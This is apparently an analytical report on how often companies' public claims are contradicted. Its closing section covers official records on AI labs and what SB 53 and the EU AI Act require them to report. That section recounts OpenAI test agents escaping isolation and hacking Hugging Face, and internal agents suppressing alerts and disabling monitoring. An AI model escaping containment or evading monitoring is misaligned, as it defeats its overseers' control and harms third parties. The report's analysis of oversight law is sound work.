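The results for single cities are less settled. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. By Waymo's own measure, San Francisco is its best city, with 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Both findings can be right because they count different crashes over different years, but someone who read only Waymo's page would not learn that San Francisco might be one of its weaker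 cities.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the IIHS study independent. The researchers are independent, but Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage they used. It would be hard to hide many serious crashes, because they usually involve police officers, injured people and their lawyers. But the 95 percent reduction in serious injuries comes from comparing about three Waymo crashes with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so a few missing reports could change the percentage noticeably.

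Empty cars are a better objection to the injury figures, because a taxi on its way to pick someone up has no passenger to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared driverless cars' crashes from the federal files, most of them Waymo's, with a national sample of human drivers' crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of the driverless cars' injured someone, compared with 66 percent of the human drivers'. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with someone inside, the share rose to 44 percent, which removes about two fifths of the gap. Jang studied what happens once a crash has occurred, so we can't simply apply the correction to Waymo's injuries per mile, but it does mean some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats rather than better driving.

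The general claim that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in the places it serves is confirmed, at least through 2024, but the exact size of the advantage is still uncertain.

### Weaknesses of official records

The federal crash files show how much an official record can depend on the company it describes. The operator writes the account of each crash and also fills in separate boxes for injuries, airbags and police. Jang had a language model read only the written accounts and judge whether each crash was serious enough for a police report. Of the 112 crashes with a deployed airbag, the model judged 20 not serious enough, and the operator's account had omitted the airbag in all 20. The same happened with 18 of 241 crashes that injured someone. The operators did report these facts to NHTSA in the boxes, but anyone who relied on the accounts would have underestimated how serious the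 crashes were. The wording may also have influenced who seemed responsible. In 26 crashes, the point of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's judgment matched in only seven.

Checking a company's press release against its filing can miss a false claim if the company left the same fact out of both. The check can also confirm a claim only because the filing repeats it. The Cruise report that left out the dragging of a pedestrian would have passed such a check until someone watched the video. The authorities' own documents also contain mistakes. The three-page agreement that ended the SolarWinds case dates the judge's 2024 ruling to 2025 in one line and gives the correct year in the next.

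Settlements cause a different problem because they end a case before anyone has tested the agency's account. The four other companies that the SEC charged over the same hacking campaign all settled and paid, while SolarWinds fought for two years and paid nothing. The evidence against the four may well have been stronger. But in October 2023 the case against SolarWinds would have looked at least as strong, and only the lawsuit exposed its weaknesses. A count of false claims is therefore too high if it includes every settlement and probably too low if it includes none. The number of cases also depends on who runs the agency, so it can fall without companies becoming more honest.

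True claims leave much less of a public record than false ones. An agency that investigates a company and finds nothing wrong often closes the file without announcing it, and a reporter whose suspicion proves unfounded usually has no story. Waymo's claim could be confirmed only because the company chose to publish its mileage. Other operators don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Companies with good numbers have more reason to publish them, so the published confirmations are also a biased sample.

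Published checks will overstate how often companies' claims are false if contradictions are more likely to be published than confirmations. Suppose reporters and agencies check 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and publish 15 of the 20 contradictions but only five of the 80 confirmations. Of the 20 published checks, 15, or 75 percent, would show a false claim, when the true share is 20 percent. Collecting more cases in the same way would not help. To estimate the rate, researchers have to choose the claims before they know how the checks will turn out, and count the ones that hold up.

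## How often are companies' public claims contradicted?

Nobody appears to have directly counted how often technology companies' public claims are contradicted. Researchers have counted related things, such as alleged fraud at large companies, missed climate targets, and apps that send out data their developers never disclosed. The results range from a few percent to more than half, largely because the researchers counted different things.

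### Why a list of failures can't give a rate

Lists of failures are much easier to find than failure rates. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, Issue One, a group that campaigns for technology reform, published a database of more than 100 broken promises by large technology companies. It includes only announcements that the company later retracted, changed or neglected. The database also mixes promises with statements of fact. Issue One explains that the "date of promise broken" sometimes comes before the date of the promise, because the evidence against a statement already existed when the company made it.

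Suppose that company A made 200 promises and broke 20 of them, or 10 percent, while company B made 2,000 and broke 40, or 2 percent. B would look twice as bad as A in a list of broken promises, because the list leaves out the promises that the companies kept. The same 60 entries would appear if the companies had made 120 promises between them and broken half, or 60,000 and broken one in a thousand.

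Lawsuit counts have the same gap. Fortune (2026) reported that shareholders had filed 51 class actions related to AI in five years, most of which included allegations that a company had overstated something. These are only allegations, and nobody knows how many statements companies made about AI in those years.

### Promises and forecasts

*Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a direct count. The researchers collected filings that 50 companies made with the SEC between 2011 and 2025, before first selling shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Three people read each filing and marked the claims about the future, and the researchers kept the 5,066 claims that at least two readers had marked. They then looked for the outcomes of 1,000 of these claims in later filings, mostly annual reports.

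The companies had delivered on 36.9 percent of the claims and partly delivered on 29.6 percent. They had failed to deliver on 3.1 percent and reversed course on 0.7 percent. The remaining 29.7 percent were unclear because evidence was missing, the deadline hadn't passed or the claim was too vague to assess. Excluding the unclear claims, the companies had failed to deliver or reversed course on 38 of 703, or 5.4 percent.

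That figure is probably too low. Nearly all the evidence came from the companies themselves, and a company that has quietly dropped a plan has little reason to mention it in its annual report. The researchers rightly didn't count a plan as failed just because the company said nothing more about it, so dropped plans usually end up among the unclear claims. The paper also includes claims that an annual report is unlikely to contradict, such as "Our mission is to connect the world through games."

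Kannan and colleagues also chose filings that contained a letter from a founder or chief executive, and these letters tend to be full of ambitious language. The researchers warn that their results do not estimate how often companies in general keep their word. The claims are also about the future, so they are closer to commitments than to statements of fact.

Emissions targets are easier to check because each has a number and a deadline. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2023), in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, studied companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used data from CDP, an organization that collects climate reports from companies, and kept only long-running targets that covered most of a company's direct emissions or most of the emissions from the energy it bought. Of the 1,041 companies that remained, 633 reported meeting their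 targets, 88 failed, and 320 stopped reporting on the target without giving an outcome.

The 88 failures are 8.5 percent of the companies, but the 320 whose targets disappeared are 31 percent. Those companies had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15 percent of them happened in 2020. If all 320 had missed their targets, the share of failures would be

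(88 + 320) ÷ 1,041 = 39%.

So the true share is somewhere between 8.5 and 39 percent, assuming that the companies that reported success were telling the truth.

Such failures rarely became news. Jiang and colleagues searched news databases and found coverage of three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. All three companies had acknowledged the failure in their own sustainability reports. The researchers found no coverage of the 320 disappearances, and no press release from any of the 88 companies about missing its target. By contrast, when 194 of the companies announced new targets, they drew 109 press releases and 218 news articles. According to Lu (2025), companies' environmental ratings improved after they announced their 2020 targets and did not change significantly after they missed them.

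Other pledges are too vague to grade one by one, so researchers compare the companies that made them with companies that didn't. In August 2019, the heads of 181 American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, committing to deliver value to employees, communities and other stakeholders, as well as to shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) found that these companies broke environmental and labor laws more often than their peers.

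Raghunandan and Rajgopal used a database of federal penalties above $5,000 and could analyze 141 of the signatories. They weighted the non-signers so that the two groups were similar in size and industry. The signatories did not improve relative to their peers after signing. The study also found no difference between non-signers and the 59 companies that signed later, after seeing the public reaction, though that is a small sample for such a test.

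This doesn't prove that the signatories broke their promise, because a company can treat its workers better than before and still pay a fine over a missing guardrail. *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, another study of the same pledge, found evidence in the signatories' favor. They were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and they had better commercial ratings for their environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found higher ESG scores, but they argue that the ratings mostly reward companies for disclosing more. Penalties are better evidence of conduct than ratings, although they include only the violations that inspectors caught.

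### What apps send and what their labels disclose

Privacy labels are the closest thing to a large sample of technology companies' factual claims. Apple requires developers to state on an app's App Store page what kinds of data the app collects. Anyone who can record the data leaving the device can check the label against it.

*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) checked the privacy disclosures of 324 apps for the Apple Vision Pro, a headset that shows digital objects in the wearer's surroundings. Apple doesn't let outside software operate the headset, so the researchers built a mechanism that presses its physical buttons and a Bluetooth device that imitates a mouse and keyboard. Their program explored each app for up to 20 minutes, recorded what the app sent over the network, and compared this traffic with the app's privacy label, privacy policy and "privacy manifest," a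 file in which developers declare data collection to Apple.

The program found at least one disclosure violation in 188 of the 324 apps, or 58 percent. Another 77 apps sent nothing during the test, and excluding them raises the share to 76 percent.

Most of the violations were omissions. Only 64 apps, or 20 percent, had a label stating that the app did not collect something it was collecting. Of the 212 privacy policies that the researchers could analyze, 12, or about 6 percent, falsely denied collecting some kind of data. Another common violation was naming the wrong recipient, for example by telling users that the developer collects data that actually goes to an advertising company. The failure rate is therefore 58, 20 or 6 percent, depending on what counts as a contradiction. Counting only explicit denials may be too narrow, since a customer who sees no mention of location data on a label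 will assume that the app doesn't collect any.

Many of the developers may not have known their disclosures were wrong. They build apps partly from software development kits, which are ready-made components from other companies for jobs such as counting users or handling subscriptions. These components sent most of the undisclosed data. Only 9.1 percent of the omissions from privacy policies involved data the developers collected themselves.

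The measurements seem fairly reliable. In a trial on 50 other apps, the program found 151 of the 157 violations that people had found by hand. It therefore missed few, though this figure doesn't show how often it raised false alarms. Apple reproduced the findings. Xiong and colleagues also wrote to the developers of 119 apps and had received ten replies when they published. Two developers agreed to make their disclosures more precise, but four disputed the results. One of the four argued that a token for tracking which advertisement led to a download is not a device identifier. Some of the 188 cases are therefore debatable. However, the count may still be too low, because 20 minutes is too short to find everything an app does.

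The problem extends beyond headsets. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites an earlier study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81 percent misrepresented their data practices in the Data Safety section, Google's version of the label. Still, the mistakes of a developer who never read the manual for a subscription component are weak evidence of how accurate a large company with its own privacy lawyers would be.

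### Reports that companies have to file

Large companies also make mistakes on forms. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires big online platforms to submit an entry to a public database each time they restrict a user's content or account, and to publish totals in periodic reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database entries with the published totals for the second half of 2025. It included the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, so the selection didn't favor platforms whose numbers looked wrong.

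The largest category is decisions that platforms make on their own initiative under their own rules. For these, the totals that Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest published were within 10 percent of those in the database. TikTok reported 259 million decisions but had entered only 169 million in the database. LinkedIn and Snapchat reported nearly 30 times as many as they had entered, and YouTube, excluding advertisements, reported about 176 times as many. X reported 21 million and had no matching entries.

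A mismatch means one of the numbers is wrong or the company counted different things in each place. Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which from the outside. Agreement does not confirm the totals either, because the platforms supplied both numbers.

YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Google, which owns YouTube, said it may have overcounted because it's difficult to track people across devices while protecting their privacy, although the figure covers signed-in users. It's hard to see what Google would gain from such an implausible number, so carelessness is a better explanation than deceit.

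Medical devices provide a much larger sample of incident disclosures. When manufacturers learn that a device has malfunctioned or may have injured or killed someone, they have 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined 4,432,548 of these reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to BMJ Group, which published the study, 71.0 percent arrived on time, 4.5 percent after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1 percent after more than 180 days.

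The other 15.5 percent, or 685,094 reports, had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's summary opens with a figure of more than 1.2 million late reports, which is only that high if it includes them. About 600,000 reports, or 13.5 percent, were definitely late.

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the overall rate is a poor guide to a typical manufacturer. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that they came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. If that's true, BD looks worse than some competitors partly because it reviewed its old records.

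The study measured whether reports were late, but not whether they were accurate. It also couldn't include incidents that manufacturers never reported, so a manufacturer that hid every incident would have no late reports.

### Estimating the fraud that nobody caught

All of these counts miss failures that stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected.

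Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including the energy company Enron. After Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen collapsed as well, and its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to examine these clients' books. Journalists and investors were also looking for similar scandals among Andersen's former clients.

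The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their method rests on two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their frauds. Under those assumptions,

detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught.

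For example, if 3 percent of the other companies were caught and 9 percent of Andersen's former clients were, the normal detection rate would be 3 ÷ 9, or one third.

The first assumption seems reasonable. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients did no worse than other companies on eight measures of known or likely fraud. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, there was no statistically significant difference in how often the two groups were caught.

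The second assumption is almost certainly false, since no amount of scrutiny exposes everything, so the method gives an upper bound on the detection rate. If another 3 percent of Andersen's former clients had committed frauds that nobody found, the true share would be 12 percent and the detection rate would be 3 ÷ 12, or a quarter. Enron also made regulators and auditors more suspicious of every other company, which biases the estimate upward too.

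The estimated detection rate depends on the kind of misconduct:

- 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed
- 0.34 for accounting restatements, in which a company corrects its earlier accounts, excluding clerical errors
- 0.47 for securities fraud that led to shareholder class actions
- 0.52 for misconduct that led the SEC to publish an accounting enforcement release

Dyck and colleagues combine the first two into a best estimate of 0.33, because new auditors were more likely to find those kinds of misconduct than the other kinds.

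The next step is the same arithmetic as for the speeding cars. Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.39 percent of large companies in any year were committing an alleged fraud that later came to light through a class action. Dividing by the detection rate gives

share committing fraud = 3.39% ÷ 0.332 = 10.2%,

with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent.

The result depends on which detection rate we use. The 3.39 percent comes from class actions, but the 0.332 detection rate comes from restatements and frauds that auditors exposed. With the detection rate for class actions, 0.47, the result would be 7.2 percent. The researchers prefer the lower rate because even a very strict auditor would probably miss something like a price-fixing agreement, which makes 0.47 too high. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't show that 0.332 is the right rate for class actions.

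A more serious problem is that the frauds are only alleged. The researchers left out dismissed cases and very small settlements, but the companies settled before any court could decide whether they had intended to deceive anyone. Some of them were probably innocent. The researchers call 10 percent a lower bound. That is true for misconduct that could lead to a substantial settlement, but not necessarily for fraud that a court would recognize.

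The estimate is also a share of companies, not of claims. Suppose 100 companies each make 1,000 statements to investors in a year, and ten of the companies make one false statement each. Then 10 percent of the companies have misled investors, but only 0.01 percent of the statements were false.

Even as an upper bound, a detection rate of one third is high compared with the 3 percent of missed emissions targets that the media covered. One likely reason is that lawyers can earn large fees by finding fraud at a big company, whereas nobody earns much by finding a missed climate target. The detection rate for class actions was lower at smaller companies, 0.29 instead of 0.47, and the researchers think this is because a small company often can't pay enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. False claims that cost investors nothing may therefore be detected less often than fraud.

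### Why the figures can't be averaged

| Study | Sample | Main result | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | 1,000 claims about the future from 50 IPO filings | 3.8% failed or reversed; 29.7% unclear | Failures that companies left out of later filings |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020 | 8.5% failed; 31% stopped reporting | Whether the reported successes were real |
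| Raghunandan and Rajgopal | 141 signatories of a pledge, compared with similar companies | More federal violations among signatories | How many companies broke the pledge |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 Vision Pro apps | 58% had a disclosure violation; 20% contradicted their label | What the developers knew |
| Trujillo and colleagues | Eight social media platforms | Three had totals within 10% of the database | Which of the two numbers was right |
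| Everhart and colleagues | 4,432,548 reports on medical devices | 13.5% late; 15.5% without usable dates | Accuracy, and incidents never reported |
| Dyck and colleagues | Large US public companies, 1998 to 2005 | About 10% committing alleged fraud in a given year | The share of statements that were false |

An average of these figures has no clear meaning because they are shares of different things: companies, apps, reports, and companies in a given year. A late report about a glucose monitor is also a different kind of failure from an accounting fraud. Averaging 8.5 percent for missed targets, 58 percent for apps, 13.5 percent for late reports and 10 percent for fraud gives 22.5 percent. If we count only the apps that contradicted their labels, 58 becomes 20 and the average drops to 13 percent, although no company has behaved differently. Weighting by sample size would be worse, because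 the 4.4 million device reports would dominate the average.

In three of the studies, plain contradictions were less common than silence. Companies stopped reporting on emissions targets more than three times as often as they reported missing them. Among the claims in IPO filings, unclear outcomes outnumbered failures by almost eight to one. Twelve apps had false denials in their privacy policies, while 137 had omissions. A reader who checks only whether a company's statements are true will miss most of these problems.

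### How to count properly

A proper count would start with the claims and look for the records afterward:

1. Define the claims to study, for example every checkable statement about privacy, safety or suppliers that the 50 largest technology companies published in 2024.
2. Draw 1,000 of them at random before looking at any evidence.
3. Publish the grading rules and the list of records to search, so that nobody can search harder when they distrust a company.
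4. Search the same records for every claim, and have two people independently grade it as contradicted, narrowed, confirmed or undecided.
5. Search again several years later, because lawsuits and investigations are slow.
6. Pick some of the undecided claims at random and find out the truth from the companies' internal records.

Kannan and colleagues did something close to the first four steps, though they relied on companies' own filings and did not choose the companies at random. The sixth step matters most because it would deliberately reproduce the accidental effect of Andersen's collapse.

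Suppose the search finds 30 of the 1,000 claims contradicted, 50 narrowed, 320 confirmed and 600 undecided. The share of false claims could be anywhere from 3 percent, if all the undecided claims are true, to 63 percent, if they are all false. The researchers then investigate 100 of the undecided claims thoroughly and find that ten are false. This suggests that about 60 of the 600 are false, which brings the total to 90, or 9 percent of all claims. Because the researchers investigated only 100 claims, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 6 to 14 percent. The public records search had found 30 of the 90 false claims, so its detection rate is one third.

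The results should also be broken down by company and by how much each claim matters. A few companies could account for most of the failures, as they did with medical devices, and a false statement about battery life is less serious than one about brakes.

The hardest part would be getting the internal records. Companies that volunteered them would probably be more honest than the rest, which would reintroduce selection bias. An agency with legal powers, such as the FTC, could in principle avoid this by sending its mandatory written questions to a random sample of companies.

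Grading thousands of claims by hand is slow, but AI models have not yet proved a good substitute. Kannan and colleagues tested several on the same 1,000 claims, and the models' grades matched human grades only 18 to 44 percent of the time. Companies had delivered on 51 percent of the claims by one model's grades, 4.5 percent by another's, and 37 percent by the human graders'. Most of the models were small, so stronger ones may do better. Researchers could already use models to search for relevant records, as long as people check the grades.

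## Which official records on AI labs exist, and what do they show so far?

Official records on AI labs are newer and sparser than those on Facebook or Tesla. Since January 2026, California has required the largest labs to file safety reports, and in August the European Union gained the power to enforce its rules. Lawsuits have also begun to reveal internal documents. But governments keep the most useful filings confidential, and few lawsuits have led to findings.

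### What labs have to file

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier models," general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares their filings with those that EU law and US securities law require.

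| Record | What the lab files | When | Who may read it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, published documents | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of its risk assessments | Framework changes within 30 days; model reports by the day of release | Anyone, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| California, incident reports | The date, a short description and why the incident qualifies | Within 15 days of discovery | State officials, who may share them with other parts of government | $1 million per violation |
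| California, risks from internal use | Summaries of the lab's assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab chooses | State officials who need to know | $1 million per violation |
| European Union | Reports of serious incidents, and answers to the European Commission's requests | Incidents without undue delay | The Commission and national authorities | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
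| US securities filings | Finances, business and main risks | Before selling shares to the public, then quarterly and yearly | Anyone | Investor lawsuits and SEC penalties; prosecution for willful falsehoods |

A safety framework is a lab's policy on which catastrophic risks it tests for and what it will do about them. SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. However, the lab largely decides what to promise, and it can change a promise later if it publishes the new version with a justification.

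SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. Unlike the FTC's test for deception, the ban exempts statements that a lab made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. To win a case, the state may therefore need evidence of what the lab's staff knew, which is usually the hardest evidence to get.

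Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the group. The EU could fine the same company €15 million.

The public can't read the incident reports, which the law exempts from public records requests. Labs submit them through a confidential portal, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. CalMatters (2025) reported that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. Starting in 2027, Cal OES will produce a yearly report that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. That report could show how common serious incidents are, but not whether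 a particular lab described one accurately.

SB 53's protection for whistleblowers may prove more useful. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and labs must not silence them or punish them for it. The protection doesn't cover employees who go to a newspaper, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook.

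*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, finds that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives labs 72 hours to report a safety incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The report describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. California's law provides more for disclosure than for verification, since it makes labs disclose how far they involved outside evaluators but doesn't require an outside audit.

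Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission can also fine a lab that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information. Testing a model directly would let officials check a lab's claims about it without relying on the lab's own documents. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so unless it takes formal action, the public may learn little.

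Securities filings are public, but they cover safety only as far as it matters to investors. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the registration document a company must file before selling shares to the public, and amended it on November 10, 2026. Investors who buy the shares can sue over a material falsehood in the S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed for four nonprofits suing the labs, cites a warning in the amended S-1 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

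A company has little reason to play down such a risk in an S-1, because a clear warning helps protect it from later lawsuits. The more common problem is that a company warns that something might happen when it already has, as Facebook did in its reports to investors. When an AI lab writes in a filing that something "may" or "could" happen, readers should therefore check whether it had already happened by the filing date.

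### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the July incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The public learned about it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

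The threshold depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident." An event has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
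4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The hack did not physically injure anyone. It also did not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe, which is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control as possible causes of a catastrophe, but they count only if the harm exceeds one of those thresholds.

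The remaining description, deception, is the only one that doesn't require harm. A model that escapes from a test environment hasn't necessarily deceived its developer. If it also hid its actions from the people monitoring it, the case for a report is stronger, but the lab is the first to judge, in private, whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This sounds closer to the definition than an escape does, but the public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report about it, because the reports are confidential.

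OpenAI was still testing the models, but that probably wasn't the main obstacle. SB 53 requires an incident report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so its reporting rules clearly allow for incidents before release. The requirement of harm excluded far more. Legislators added part of that requirement deliberately. A California Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm." SB 53's whistleblower section has a slightly broader definition, which includes stolen model weights that lead only to property damage.

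Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reported that Wiener considers the veto a mistake. SB 1047 would have required labs to report, within 72 hours, incidents in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The July hack would have been more likely to qualify under that wording, though a lab could still have disputed whether it increased the risk.

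OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 on August 21, 2026. It had lobbied against the law the year before, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes two requests:

- Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.
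- Developers would need stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop it from getting around the lab's internal controls.

OpenAI's definition mentions only third parties, so it would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face but not an attack on the lab's own systems. That omission is serious, because a model that can take over the systems meant to contain it may be more dangerous than one that steals a customer list. A duty to monitor also helps outsiders only if labs must report what they find.

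Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from competitors that can't afford to comply. OpenAI had made a similar argument about small companies when it opposed state rules in 2025. The objection is weaker if the new duties apply only above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, which would exempt most startups. Kimura also acknowledged that the rules might be necessary even if they benefit OpenAI.

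The EU may have a similar gap. Its AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts incidents like OpenAI's outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

### Internal notes at OpenAI

Lawsuits can make public documents that no reporting law requires companies to disclose. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding promise to operate as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. He sought more than $130 billion from OpenAI and its financial backer Microsoft. OpenAI called the suit "baseless," The Sacramento Bee reported.

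The most revealing documents were private notes by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In late 2017, the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would be a lie if they switched to a for-profit structure three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the notes selectively. It said Musk had agreed at the time that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, and had wanted to run it.

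The notes are strong evidence of what Brockman thought at the time, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's public claims, since the question in 2017 was mainly what to tell Musk. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. We can therefore say that OpenAI changed its commitment, which at least one of its leaders had doubted more than a year earlier.

The case also produced sworn testimony about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, confirmed in a 2025 deposition that he had written a memo to board members before they fired Altman in November 2023. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying to colleagues. Sutskever said much of the material had come from one other executive, Mira Murati, so the memo doesn't independently confirm her account. The board reinstated Altman within days, and a law firm it later hired concluded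 that his conduct had not required removal. A leader who misleads colleagues may also mislead the public, but the memo concerned how Altman ran the company.

During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups argued that the evidence showed OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. It asked California's attorney general to revisit the deal that had let OpenAI restructure, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition had opposed the terms of that deal, so its reading of the exhibits is not neutral.

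In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise or whose account of 2017 was right. The exhibits remain available, so anyone can compare them with what the company said.

### How many turbines was xAI running?

Local permits can be useful too, because data centers need power and generators pollute the air. Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines. In January 2025, it applied to the county health department for a permit for 15 turbines.

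That spring, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, had the site photographed from the air and counted 35 turbines. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were on and the others were in storage. The group then released thermal images that showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat.

The images contradict the mayor's statement, at least for the day of the flight. They are weaker evidence against xAI, because it's unclear what the company had told him. The permit application is consistent with the images, since it covered the turbines xAI wanted to keep, not the temporary ones. But someone who read only the application would have thought the site had fewer than half as many turbines as it did.

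xAI claimed that its temporary turbines complied with the law. The health department's position was that such units didn't need its permit if they stayed for less than a year. The environmental group disagreed, arguing that federal clean air rules applied from the start. Thermal images can't settle that legal question. In July 2025, the department granted the permit for 15 turbines.

### Lawsuits and inquiries that are still open

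The remaining cases have not yet produced findings. Most concern OpenAI, which may reflect its size and the publicity around the July incident as much as its conduct.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the suit has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, played down its errors and ignored warnings from experts inside and outside the company. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

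By mid-November, at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Boone. They allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. As with Meta, a promise to keep improving is hard to contradict. The states will have a stronger case if they find a specific assurance, such as a stated rate of safe answers, and an internal test with a different result.

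Officials began collecting records about the July incident soon after OpenAI disclosed it. Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve everything related to the hack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). The letter would make any later loss of data much harder to excuse as carelessness, an argument Tesla could at least make about its crash data, but it doesn't prove anything about what OpenAI did. Officials' press releases also need checking. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, although the company was testing the model internally.

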